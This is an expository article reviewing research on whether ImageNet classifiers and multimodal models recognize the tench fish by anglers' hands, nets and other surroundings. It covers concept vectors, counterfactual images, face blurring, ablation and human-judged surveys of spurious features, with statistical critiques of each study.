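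| Tested network | Probability left, squares chosen by BagNet (33 pixels) | Probability left, squares chosen by DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In three of the four networks, masking the squares chosen by BagNet lowered confidence more than masking those chosen by DeepLIFT, even though BagNet had no access to the network being tested. The parts of the image that matter to BagNet therefore also matter to ordinary networks. But the deeper networks lost less confidence, and Brendel and Bethge conclude only that many networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part".

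This makes it likely that fingers also raise the tench score in VGG-16, largely regardless of what else is in the picture. In a deeper network, fingers might count only when they are next to scales. That would be a milder flaw, because a hand around a coffee mug would then add nothing to the score. The comparisons covered ImageNet as a whole and didn't examine the tench separately, so they don't settle this.

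### A direction for "human face"

An advantage of concept vectors is that they work on an ordinary trained network. A researcher collects examples and counterexamples of a named concept, such as a face, and records the activations $z$ that each produces in one layer. A simple classifier then learns weights $v$ and a constant $b$ so that $v\cdot z+b$ is positive for the examples and negative for the counterexamples. The concept vector is $v$, a direction in the layer's activations that usually involves many units.

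The next step measures what this direction does to a class. If $f_c$ is the network's output for class $c$ as a function of the layer's activations, then

$$S_c(x)=\nabla_z f_c(z)\cdot v$$

is the rate at which the output rises when the activations for picture $x$ move slightly in the direction of $v$. The usual summary, the TCAV score, is the share of pictures for which $S_c(x)$ is positive. An irrelevant concept should score about 50 percent.

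Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, used feedback from a user to extract visual concepts from the image classifier ResNet-101. They drew 200 pictures from each of ten classes, including tench, barracouta, tiger, church and balloon. An algorithm cut each picture into about 12 regions of similar colour and texture, and the program enlarged each region and filled the space around it with grey. A user then marked four or five regions that showed a chosen concept and as many that did not. A small network on top of ResNet-101's final convolutional layer learned from these examples and gave every region a confidence between 0 and 1 that it showed the concept. The user corrected the network's most confident mistakes and trained it again, until all the regions it selected showed the concept.

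The researchers obtained concepts for faces, fish, stripes and sky. According to the TCAV scores, the human face was highly relevant to "tench". Zhao and colleagues note that this agrees with Summit, although the network is different, and suggest that the cause is the photographs rather than the architecture.

The TCAV score depends little on the size of the effect. A direction that raises the output by a tiny amount in every picture gets the highest possible score. In ResNet-101, only an average and a weighted sum come after the final convolutional layer, so the derivative of the class score is the same for every picture, and the share of pictures with a positive derivative can only be 0 or 100 percent. Values in between arise if $f_c$ is the probability, which also depends on how the other classes score. Zhao and colleagues present the tench result as a bar in a chart, with no test of whether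 it could be due to chance.

### Vectors fitted without the concept

More fundamentally, a vector meant to represent faces may not do so. Researchers have usually checked this by testing how well the vector separates new examples from counterexamples. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) showed that a vector can pass this test without representing the concept.

The researchers worked with ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, fitting each vector to 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. For horses, for example, they first fitted a vector in the normal way and ran it on further pictures that contained no horse. It wrongly classified some of these as horses, perhaps because they showed a pasture. They then fitted a second vector using 50 of these mistakes in place of the horse pictures, so none of its examples contained a horse. On new pictures, vectors fitted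 to mistakes still detected the object with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the normal vectors and 50 percent for guessing.

The two vectors for the same object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, had a cosine of only 0.44. In another test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut out the objects and placed them on random backgrounds. The accuracy of the normal vectors fell from 83 to 55 percent, barely better than guessing.

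Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did not test the tench, but the 2021 face vector could have the same fault. Many of the faces in that sample presumably came from photographs of tench and barracouta, another fish that anglers like to display. A vector fitted to them might partly represent caps, waterproof jackets or river banks. It would then raise the output for "tench" even if the network did not use faces.

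Two features of the earlier study reduce this risk. Zhao and colleagues fitted their concepts to cut-out regions on grey, which removes most of the background, while Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used whole pictures. The small network of 2021 also applied the same weights at every position, and in the 2025 tests such vectors did slightly better on random backgrounds. Concept vectors were still of some use in those tests, where a vector fitted for "dog" raised the output for dog breeds about 70 percent of the time and for most other classes about half the time. So the face result probably reflects something about anglers, but it is weak evidence that the face itself matters.

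### Making a photograph look more like a tench to the network

A counterfactual image needs no list of concepts. The computer alters a photograph to raise the probability of a chosen class, and a viewer looks at what has appeared. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, a group at the University of Tübingen searched for

$$\hat x=\arg\max_x\;\log p(k\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\sum_i |x_i-x_{0,i}|^{1.5}\Big)^{1/1.5}\le\epsilon$$

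where $x_0$ is the original photograph, $k$ the chosen class and $\epsilon$ a budget for the total change. This resembles feature visualization for a whole class, except that the search starts from a photograph and can't move far from it.

The exponent determines how much of the budget many small changes use compared with a few large ones. Changing one pixel value by 1 uses 1 unit whatever the exponent. Changing a hundred values by 0.01 each also uses 1 unit if the exponent is 1, but only about 0.22 if it is 1.5 and 0.1 if it is 2. With an exponent of 2, the search therefore spread faint changes over the whole background. With an exponent of 1, it gave a few pixels garish colours. The Tübingen group settled on 1.5, which mostly confined the changes to the object.

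The method fails on ordinary networks. When the group applied it to a standard ResNet-50, the probability of the chosen class rose to nearly 1, but the picture showed no visible feature of that class. The search had found an adversarial example, a faint pattern that changes the network's output but is meaningless to a person. The group therefore used a robust model, which is trained on pictures that are slightly altered throughout training to provoke mistakes. Faint patterns have much less effect on such a model, so the search can raise the probability only by adding something that a viewer can see.

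The robust ResNet-50 labelled 57.5 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 76.0 percent for the standard version. When the pictures were deliberately changed by small amounts, the robust version still labelled 44.6 percent correctly, while the standard version's accuracy fell to zero.

When the chosen class was "tench", some of the altered photographs showed human fingers and even faces. The published examples start from three photographs. The group concludes that the model has learned fingers in particular as a feature of the class.

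These images are good evidence that fingers raise the tench probability in this network, because nothing else in the procedure favours fingers, but they are poor evidence of how much fingers matter compared with the fish. The search maximizes the gain in probability for a limited change to the image, and a finger takes fewer changed pixels than a fish. The group makes a similar observation about the white shark. When they altered a photograph of a coral reef, the target "tiger shark" produced a shark, but "white shark" produced only a grid, because many of that class's training photographs show the bars of a diving cage, and bars were apparently easier to paint than the animal.

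A robust model is also not the kind of network that most people use, and it might depend on fingers more or less than a standard one. The group checked for such a difference with another class, "granny smith", a green apple. Altering pictures towards that class had produced shapes like lettering, and 90 of its 1,300 training pictures carried a watermark, 53 of them from the same photo agency. When the researchers added that agency's watermark to test pictures, the share of the standard ResNet-50's "granny smith" labels that were correct fell from 90.3 to 53.2 percent, so the shortcut found in the robust model also existed in the standard one. The group did not run a similar test for the tench by adding fingers to pictures.

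### Counterfactual images from ordinary networks

Later the same year, *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to networks without robust training. It used a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The computer adds noise to a photograph until it is halfway to pure noise, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. At every step, the computer nudges the picture towards the chosen class and also back towards the original.

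The nudge towards the class has to come from the network under examination, but an ordinary network's gradient again produced hardly any visible change. Augustin and colleagues therefore borrowed the gradient of the robust ResNet-50 and turned it until it lay within 30 degrees of the ordinary network's gradient. If $g$ is the ordinary gradient scaled to length 1, and $r$ is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to it, also scaled to length 1, the new direction is

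$$u=\cos(30^\circ)\,g+\sin(30^\circ)\,r\approx 0.87\,g+0.5\,r$$

whenever the two gradients start out more than 30 degrees apart. A small step in this direction still raises the ordinary network's probability for the class. With angles of 15 degrees or less, the pictures often showed no feature of the new class, so the method depends on a substantial contribution from the robust model.

Tench images made with the diffusion model for the robust ResNet-50, which needs no borrowing, again contained faces and hands. Augustin and colleagues then tried two ordinary networks, the convolutional ConvNeXt and the transformer Swin, and the human features appeared only in some cases.

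The images from the two ordinary networks are difficult to interpret. The borrowed gradient comes from a model already known to associate tench with hands, so it could have produced some of the hands. The diffusion model also learned from ImageNet photographs. It had no class labels, but it might well have added fingers once a picture began to look like a fish in front of a person. However, the gradient and the diffusion model were used every time, and hands did not always appear, so the ordinary networks must have had some influence on the result.

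If the association really is weaker in Swin and ConvNeXt, their training may explain it. Both networks were trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, with about 22,000 classes, before the usual 1,000. The lettering for "granny smith" did not appear in either network's images. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the larger collection may have reduced that shortcut, but say that confirming this would take a more detailed analysis.

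### People and wrong labels among the fish

The researchers who found these human features all attribute them to the training photographs, but none gives a count. An audit of ImageNet's animals comes closer to one. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 experts with at least graduate-level training to examine the 13,450 validation pictures in the 269 classes of wild animals. Two of the experts checked the 16 fish classes, which have 50 pictures each.

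The experts found people in 24.6 percent of the fish pictures, compared with 6.7 percent of all the wildlife pictures and 1.0 percent of the bird pictures. Most of the fish pictures with people were of tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon or gar. People appeared in 61.6 percent of the pictures in these five classes, or about 154 of 250, and in about 8 percent of those in the other eleven fish classes, or about 43 of 550. The true figures may be slightly lower, because a picture counted as showing a person if the two experts disagreed. Luccioni and Rolnick give no separate figure for the tench. They examined only validation pictures, but the training pictures came from the same kinds of search.

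With this distribution, a hand in the image distinguishes tench quite well from goldfish or lionfish, but hardly at all from coho salmon or sturgeon, unless anglers hold those fish noticeably differently. A network that relied on hands alone would constantly confuse the five classes.

The audit's experts also judged that 12.3 percent of the wildlife pictures did not show the animal named in the label. The rate was lowest for birds, at 7 percent, and highest for reptiles, at 27 percent, so fish lie in between. No fish is among the ten worst classes, in which at least 60 percent of the labels were wrong. The contest's organizers found far lower error rates when they checked classes of all kinds. Luccioni and Rolnick attribute most of the errors to inexperience, since neither the people who captioned the photographs nor the workers who confirmed the labels were specialists.

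Wrong labels could strengthen a shortcut. If some of the pictures labelled "tench" show a different fish in an angler's hands, the fish's body predicts the label a little less reliably during training, while the hands predict it as well as before. The audit doesn't establish how often tench pictures are mislabelled in this way.

### What the agreement is worth

The agreement between these studies does rule out some explanations. Summit's result was not just a product of its threshold or of the way its designers named the units, because fingers also appeared with BagNet, which has no such threshold, and in a search for counterfactual images, which involves no named units. The result is also unlikely to be peculiar to InceptionV1, since human features turned up in several versions of ResNet and, less consistently, in Swin and ConvNeXt.

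The studies are only partly independent. Brendel and Bethge published in the same year as Summit and do not cite it, so they probably found the fingers independently. By 2021 the association between tench and fingers was familiar. Zhao and colleagues refer to Summit's tench before they describe their own method, and a user of their program has to choose which concepts to fit. The Tübingen group introduces the tench as a well-known case, and Augustin and colleagues set out to reproduce it. These later studies are useful checks, but researchers who expect hands are likely to notice them and may overlook a less obvious feature, such as the green of a river bank.

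More importantly, every network had learned from the same tench photographs. If hands accompany the fish in most of them, almost any network that can detect hands will benefit from using them, and five networks that do so are hardly better evidence than two. Their agreement is no evidence about a classifier trained on pictures from divers or fish farms. Zhao and colleagues' explanation that the photographs are responsible is plausible, but comparing architectures can't confirm it. Testing it would require training two copies of one architecture, one on the usual tench pictures and the other on pictures without people. If the photographs are responsible, fingers should raise the tench score in the first copy and make little difference in the second.

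## Tests that change the pictures or switch off units

The evidence so far links the tench, a fish, with hands in several networks, and in some of them fingers raise the tench score. A network could still recognize the fish without an angler. Testing this requires removing the angler, either from the photographs or from the network's internal activity, and checking whether the label changes.

### Necessity and sufficiency

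A feature is necessary for a label if the classifier stops giving that label when the feature is missing, and sufficient if the classifier gives the label when the feature is present but the object isn't. For the label "tench", photographs of tench that nobody is holding test whether a hand is necessary, and photographs of hands without a tench test whether a hand is sufficient.

Few features are fully necessary or fully sufficient, so experiments compare rates. If $\hat y$ is the label that the classifier gives, the comparisons are

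$$G_{\text{nec}} = P(\hat y=\text{tench}\mid\text{fish, hand}) - P(\hat y=\text{tench}\mid\text{fish, no hand})$$

$$G_{\text{suf}} = P(\hat y=\text{tench}\mid\text{no fish, hand}) - P(\hat y=\text{tench}\mid\text{no fish, no hand})$$

If the pictures are otherwise alike, both gaps are zero for a classifier that ignores hands, but they can also be zero for one that uses hands. In an invented example, a classifier labels a picture "tench" whenever the score is above 10. A clear view of the fish adds 12 to the score, a half-hidden fish adds 7, and a hand adds 4.

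| Picture | Score | Label "tench"? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear fish in a hand | 16 | yes |
| Clear fish, no hand | 12 | yes |
| Half-hidden fish in a hand | 11 | yes |
| Half-hidden fish, no hand | 7 | no |
| Coffee mug in a hand | 4 | no |

The hand always adds the same amount to the score, but removing it changes the label only when the fish is half hidden, and a hand alone never produces the label. Someone who tested only clear photographs would find no loss of accuracy and could wrongly conclude that hands don't affect the score. A real classifier chooses the highest-scoring class instead of using a fixed pass mark, but if that class has a large lead, removing the hand can lower its score considerably without changing the label.

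### Tench in nets and under water

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested whether a network needs an angler in the picture to recognize a tench. They define a blindspot as a group of pictures that share a recognizable theme and on which a classifier does much worse than on the rest. They thought Summit's graph for the tench implied a blindspot, because a network that relies on hands holding fish should do badly on pictures of tench without people.

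The researchers started with the training photographs of the class "tench". As with activation atlases, they used an algorithm to arrange activations on a flat map. Each point represented one picture's activations in the network's second-to-last layer, and its colour showed the network's confidence in "tench". They then looked at the pictures in the low-confidence regions. The network was about as confident for tench in a net as for tench in people's hands. It was less confident for tench under water, with an average of 84 percent. The map also showed a group of mislabelled pictures with an average confidence of 10 percent.

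Such a map can suggest a blindspot, but a viewer who picks out the pictures the network gets wrong will overestimate the error rate. Plumb and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that correctly labels 90 percent of zebras photographed with people. A search method that returns only the other 10 percent would make it look as if the classifier never recognized such zebras. The researchers therefore collected 40 new photographs from Google Images for each description of the tench.

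| New photographs | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tench held by people | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Tench in a net | 39 of 40 | 98% |
| Tench under water | 35 of 40 | 88% |

Plumb and colleagues conclude that "tench without people" describes the weakness too broadly and that the underwater pictures cause the drop. They don't name the network they tested, but their other experiments used ResNet-18, so the figures may not hold for the InceptionV1 network that Summit examined.

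These 120 photographs are good evidence against the strongest version of the claim about hands. A classifier that needed a person in the picture could not have labelled 74 of the 80 other photographs correctly, unless many of them also showed a hand. Some of the photographs with nets may show one, since someone is usually holding a landing net.

The result is weaker evidence that the network recognizes the fish by its body, because a net is also a spurious feature and probably appears with tench in the training photographs. If the network had learned to associate tench with angling in general, it would do well on tench in nets and worse on tench under water, where the hands, net and river bank are missing. This would explain the accuracies as well as a problem with underwater pictures would.

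Underwater photographs also differ from the others in more than the absence of an angler. The water changes the colours and blurs the fish's outline. Anglers tend to hold a fish sideways and close to the camera, while a swimming tench may be small or face away. Plumb and colleagues had the same difficulty with photographs of cups in sports stadiums. Their network did poorly on them, but they couldn't tell whether this was because the usual dining table was absent or because the cups were too small to recognize. For the tench, pairs of pictures that differ only in whether a hand is present would separate the effect of the hand from the effects of the other differences.

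Overlap with the training set may also have raised the accuracies. ImageNet's collectors used search engines too, so the training set could have included some of the pictures from Google Images. Overlap seems most likely for the typical photographs of anglers, on which the network made no mistakes.

A network could plausibly do well on pictures unlike most of its training set. In a separate experiment with computer-drawn shapes, Plumb and colleagues tried to create blindspots by leaving whole groups of pictures out of the training data. They tested 50 combinations of dataset and omitted groups, and none of the omissions reliably made the network worse on the missing pictures. Photographs vary far more than drawings of squares and circles, so the experiment shows only that rarity in the training data doesn't necessarily lead to failure.

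### How much five errors can establish

The underwater result depends on five wrong labels. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a split if the network were equally accurate on both groups. Comparing the underwater photographs with those of people holding tench, there are 80 photographs and five errors, and the probability that all five fall in the underwater group is

$$\frac{\binom{40}{5}}{\binom{80}{5}}=\frac{658{,}008}{24{,}040{,}016}\approx 0.027$$

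Because the errors could equally have fallen in the other group, the two-sided $p$ is double this, about 0.055, which is just above the conventional limit of 0.05. With one fewer error under water, it would be 0.12.

The evidence looks somewhat stronger if the photographs in nets are included. The researchers formed their hypothesis from the training pictures before they collected the new ones, so it is fair to compare the underwater photographs with all the others. There were five errors in the 40 underwater photographs and one in the other 80 ($p \approx 0.015$). If the photographs are instead divided by whether they show people, there were no errors in the 40 with people and six in the 80 without ($p \approx 0.18$). The errors therefore fit "under water" slightly better than "without people" as a description of the weakness.

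The size of the weakness is even less certain, because five errors in 40 are compatible with a true error rate from about 4 to 27 percent. Testing more photographs would easily resolve much of this uncertainty. If 80 photographs per group gave the same accuracies of 100 and 88 percent, $p$ would fall to about 0.001.

### Blurring the faces in ImageNet

Researchers can hide the people in the photographs they have instead of looking for photographs without people. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) obscured faces throughout the dataset. They did this to protect the privacy of people who happened to be in the pictures, but their experiments also test how much classifiers depend on faces.

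The researchers ran Amazon's face detector on all 1,431,093 pictures, then paid workers on Mechanical Turk to correct its boxes. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, or 17 percent of the total. In 106 classes, more than half of the pictures showed a face, and in 216 classes more than a quarter did. The share was highest for "bridegroom", at 97.5 percent, and lowest for a saltwater fish called the rock beauty, at 0.1 percent. Faces appeared in 59 percent of clothing pictures and 48 percent of musical instrument pictures, but in fewer than 2 percent of bird pictures.

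Yang and colleagues don't report a figure for the tench, but anyone could use their released annotations to count the tench photographs with faces. That count would leave out hands and any anglers whose heads are outside the frame.

Yang and colleagues trained 15 network designs on the original pictures and again on pictures with blurred faces, three times each. They tested each network on the same kind of pictures it had been trained on. On average, the networks trained on blurred faces had the right label among their top five 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent for those trained on the originals. The researchers reported an average loss of 0.4 points. Covering the faces with grey rectangles led to an average loss of 0.7 points.

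This shows that a network can learn to classify ImageNet almost as well without seeing faces clearly. It doesn't show that a network trained on the original pictures ignores faces, because training on blurred pictures produces a different network. That network can learn to use scales or fins wherever a face no longer helps, while one trained on the originals might still rely on faces.

In a smaller, more direct experiment in the appendix, Yang and colleagues tested 24 networks trained on the original pictures on pictures with blurred faces, so the networks could not adapt to the blurring. Average top-five accuracy fell by 0.7 points. For GoogLeNet, the same design as Summit's InceptionV1, it fell from 89.5 to 88.7 percent. Blurring therefore left most correct labels unchanged, even though the networks had always been able to use faces.

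Some of this loss comes from the alteration itself. The researchers also covered the faces with rectangles of various colours. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points when the rectangles were ImageNet's average colour, a shade of grey, and by 1.5 points when they were blue. The missing faces can't explain the 0.4-point difference, because both colours hid the same parts of the pictures.

These averages mean little for the tench, which is one class in 1,000. A network that failed on every tench picture would lose only 0.1 points of overall accuracy. Among the networks trained and tested on blurred pictures, accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points for classes in which the blur covered less than 1 percent of the picture, and by 4.0 points for those in which it covered at least 8 percent. It fell by 8.9 points for "harmonica" and 8.7 for "mask". Both objects are usually pictured against a face, so blurring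 the face also damaged the object. An angler's face is usually above the fish, so blurring it would leave the fish intact.

Even a figure for the tench would need careful interpretation. With faces blurred, accuracy fell by 12.8 points for "Eskimo dog" and rose by 16.9 for "Siberian husky", although most pictures of these dogs show no human face. Yang and colleagues found that the two breeds look so alike that the networks choose between them almost arbitrarily, and retraining had changed which one they predicted more often. When they counted a label as correct if it was among the top five predictions, the changes shrank to 0.4 and 0.2 points. Retraining could cause a similar shift between the tench and another fish.

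The hands also stayed visible, so fingers around a fish looked the same as before. A blurred face above a jacket still indicates a person. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether classifiers use faces, but hardly any about whether they use fingers.

### Switching off a unit

Hiding a hand changes the picture and leaves the network alone. Ablation does the opposite: the researcher runs the network on an unaltered photograph but sets the activation map of a chosen unit to zero, and the later layers compute their results from what remains. The effect of unit $j$ on the score for class $c$ is

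$$D_{cj}(x)=s_c(x)-s_c(x\mid A_j=0)$$

For a unit in mixed5b, this is the unit's term in the weighted sum, but computing it for a unit in an earlier layer requires running the rest of the network again.

Zero isn't always a neutral value. If a unit is moderately active in almost every photograph, later layers have learned with that activity present, so removing it can disrupt labels unrelated to the unit's meaning. A common alternative is to replace the activation with its average over many pictures. Switching off other units of similar strength and comparing the effects helps to separate the loss of a particular feature from general damage.

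An ablation can also miss a feature that several units detect. Suppose that two units respond to hands, with activations of 6 and 5, and that a later layer adds the larger of the two to the tench score. A network can compute this with ordinary units, because

$$\max(a,b)=b+\max(0,\,a-b)$$

Switching off the stronger unit lowers the score by 1 and switching off the weaker one doesn't change it, but switching off both lowers it by 6. Someone who tested the units one at a time would greatly underestimate the role of hands. This is a practical concern because the tench graph contains many such units.

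A useful version of the experiment, which Hohman and colleagues did not run, would disable all the hand units together and compare the effect on different photographs. If the units raise the tench score by detecting hands, the score should fall for fish held by an angler and stay about the same for fish under water. If it falls equally for both, the units probably respond to something on the fish, even if their visualizations look like hands. If it stays the same for both, either the units are active but contribute little to the score, or other units can take their place.

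Ablation and altered photographs therefore test different things. A unit for hands holding fish may respond partly to the fish, so switching it off can remove more than the hand's influence. Hiding the hand in the photograph removes its influence through every unit, but the edit may leave a smudge.

### Nets, docks and reeds in multimodal models

The experiments so far used classifiers that choose from a fixed list of classes. Multimodal language models take a picture and a question and reply in words, so a person can ask one directly whether a photograph contains a tench. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five such models also depend on an object's usual surroundings. Most of the models were small, and the newest, Qwen3.5, was from February 2026.

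For each class, the researchers asked GPT-4 to list 32 objects that often appear in pictures of it but are not part of it, and used further questions to discard unsuitable ones. An object detector then scored every picture of the class for each remaining object. For the tench, the 50 pictures with the highest scores for "net" would form one group and the 50 with the lowest another. The model answered three versions of the yes-or-no question about each picture, and the recognition gap was the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two groups. This gap corresponds to $G_{\text{nec}}$, with a net in place of the hand.

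Hosseini and colleagues also measured a false-alarm gap, which corresponds to $G_{\text{suf}}$. For this they used 5,000 pictures from other classes and compared those with and without the cue. In both tests they reported only the cue with the largest gap. These are the results for the tench, in percentage points:

| Model | Largest recognition gap | Largest false-alarm gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | net, 10.0 | net, 6.0 |
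| Qwen3.5 | dock, 8.7 | lure, 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | reed, 22.0 | lure, 2.7 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | fishing rod, 18.0 | lure, 20.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | reed, 5.3 | net, 2.0 |

All these cues belong to the water's edge or to an angler's equipment. They fit the suspicion that "tench" has become associated with angling as a whole, and that hands are only one sign of it. Hands and people may still matter, even though they are missing from the table. They may have had a smaller gap than the winning cue, or GPT-4 may never have suggested them.

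The false-alarm gaps probably have another cause besides the cues. The 5,000 pictures came from the other 99 classes in the study. The researchers had taken these classes from Spurious ImageNet, a test set of photographs that show a cue without its object. Three of the 99 classes, sturgeon, gar and barracouta, are also fish. A random sample would contain about 50 pictures of each, more than enough to fill a group of 50 with photographs of anglers and their catch. When LLaVA wrongly reported a tench in a picture with a lure, it may have been because it mistook another fish for a tench, not because of the lure.

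Hosseini and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting the object and keeping its surroundings, in an experiment on 15 other classes, none of them fish. These models divide a picture into small patches, and the researchers removed every patch that contained part of the object before the model processed the rest. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50 percent of the pictures where the usual cues were prominent and in 37 percent of the others. It reported the object in 7 percent of entirely black pictures.

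The surroundings were therefore often enough for a "yes". The 13-point difference is better evidence about the cues than the 50 percent rate, because the deletion affected both groups and could itself have confused the model. Hosseini and colleagues also attribute the high rates partly to how unusual such pictures are.

In another experiment on the same 15 classes, they tested whether the bias comes from the part of the model that processes pictures. They trained simple classifiers on the output of Qwen2-VL's image network, without its language model, and found an average recognition gap of 8.2 points, compared with about 6 for the complete model. The image network alone is evidently enough to produce such gaps, although the classes with large gaps often differed between the two tests.

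### The largest of 32 gaps

Reporting only the largest gap makes a cue look more influential than it is. Suppose that a model recognizes 90 percent of tench whatever else is in the picture. The share of "yes" answers will still differ between two random groups of 50 pictures, and if the answers are independent, the standard deviation of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.9\times 0.1}{50}}=0.06$$

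or 6 points. By chance, a single irrelevant cue will have a gap of 10 points or more about 5 percent of the time. With 32 unrelated cues, at least one will reach 10 points about 80 percent of the time, and the largest gap will average about 12 points. The real inflation is probably smaller, because some of the 32 suggestions were discarded and because cues such as nets and fishing rods tend to appear in the same photographs.

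Hosseini and colleagues measured the inflation by putting the pictures in 16 random orders and taking the largest gap. Over the 100 ImageNet classes, the average gap was 5.0 points for random orders and 6.7 for the actual cues with Qwen2-VL, 8.3 and 11.9 with GPT-4o-mini, 8.4 and 15.7 with LLaVA, and 9.4 and 17.7 with Llama 3.2. The models therefore depend on surroundings in general, but chance could account for half or more of the average gap for the actual cues.

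For the tench, GPT-4o-mini's gap of 5.3 points is smaller than that model's average gap from random orders. The gaps for the other three models with a baseline are about twice the random average, which is some evidence of a real effect. But the random average covers all 100 classes and may be too low for the tench, because chance gaps are larger when a model often fails to recognize the object. If Llama 3.2 recognized only 60 percent of tench, the largest of 16 random gaps would average about 17 points, not far below the 22 points for reeds.

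The researchers could remove the inflation by choosing the cue on one half of the photographs and measuring its gap on the other. The new photographs of tench from Google Images served the same purpose for the classifier, because nobody had used them to decide that underwater pictures were the problem.

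## Surveys of many classes

The researchers who studied the tench after Summit already had a reason to look at it. ImageNet has 999 other classes, and inspecting thousands of units for each is impractical. A survey needs a rule that picks a few units per class and a quick way to decide whether each unit responds to the object or to its surroundings. Two groups built such surveys with human judges, and their results for the tench differ.

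### Five units for each class

Singla and Feizi used a robust ResNet-50, because the units of robust models tend to respond to things that people can recognize. Its second-to-last layer has 2,048 units, which they ranked for each class $c$ by importance:

$$I_{cj}=w_{cj}\,\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\bar a_j(x)$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of training pictures that the network labels $c$, $\bar a_j(x)$ is the unit's average activation over picture $x$, and $w_{cj}$ is its weight for the class. The result is the unit's average contribution to the class score. Unlike Summit's counts, it accounts for the unit's weight for the class. The researchers kept the five most important units for each class.

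The survey covered only 232 classes to limit the cost. It included those on which a standard and a robust ResNet-50 had done best or worst, so the sample isn't representative of ImageNet. The 232 classes gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a unit.

Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair from two panels. The first panel showed the five pictures that activated the unit most, out of those that the network assigned to the class. Each picture came with a heat map (the unit's activation map laid over the picture in colour) and a copy altered by computer to raise the activation further. The second panel gave the class's names, a definition, Wikipedia links and three validation pictures. Workers decided whether the red area of the heat maps lay on the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason. A unit counted as spurious if most of the five workers chose a separate object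 or the background.

Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognizable without them, so the final question was whether the feature is part of the object.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. Spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the first three, so limiting the survey to five units per class probably missed others.

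The altered copies had little influence on these judgements. In their written reasons, workers used "highlighted", the survey's term for the heat maps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", its term for the altered copies, only 29 times. The instructions allowed them to ignore the altered copies unless the red area covered several things at once.

### Noise in the marked region

Singla and Feizi next tested whether an ordinary network relies on the features that the workers had marked. For each unit, they took the class's 65 training pictures that activated it most. To check that the heat maps still marked the same feature, they asked workers to compare the five of these pictures that activated the unit most with the five that activated it least. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, the majority of workers saw the same feature in both groups.

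They then added noise to the marked region of each picture:

$$x'=x+\sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

The noise $z$ is a random value for every pixel, and $m$ is the heat map, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The symbol $\odot$ means that the two are multiplied pixel by pixel, so the noise is strongest where the unit responds most. The overall strength of the noise is $\sigma$, usually 0.25, at which a person can still recognize everything in the picture. The researchers preferred noise to a black patch because a network was not trained on images with black patches and might fail for that reason alone.

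Fingers are a spurious feature for the class "band aid". Adding noise to the region marked by the class's most important unit lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by 41.5 percentage points, or 27 of the 65 pictures. Noise in the region marked by a second spurious unit lowered it by 43.1 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

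These comparisons have a weakness, because a stretch of background usually covers more of the picture than a bird's head and so receives more noise in total. Singla and Feizi therefore repeated some tests with stronger noise on the core feature, until the average change to the picture was about the same. They report similar trends, but the figures for single classes are mixed. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for six of them:

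| Class | Spurious region | Core region, same $\sigma$ | Core region, similar total noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 46.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Lycaenid (a butterfly) | 43.1 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| Ostrich | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Bulbul | 27.7 | 4.6 | 29.2 |
| Jacamar | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Coucal | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |

For the drake, noise on the surroundings still does far more damage than noise on the bird, but for two other birds, the jacamar and the coucal, it does less. Comparing equal totals of noise isn't entirely fair either, because the same total is more intense when it falls on a smaller area.

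Across all the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on core features as from noise on spurious ones. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) object that this result doesn't show whether the spurious features are harmful, by which they mean sufficient on their own for the network to predict the label. Adding noise can't show this because the object is always in the picture. They also point out that such tests need accurate outlines, which take a lot of work to make by hand.

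The objection holds for sufficiency. But a network that stops recognizing 27 of 65 pictures when noise is added to one region, and hardly any when it is added to another, is evidently sensitive to the first region. The noise test is therefore more convincing for a class like the drake, where the difference remains after correcting for total noise, than for all 93 classes as a group.

### From 232 classes to all 1,000

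Singla and Feizi, with two colleagues, later extended the survey to all 1,000 classes in *Spuriosity Rankings*, using five units per class. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs (12.6 percent) spurious, spread over 357 classes. The rate in the first survey was 13.8 percent, so its unusual choice of classes had made little difference to the overall rate.

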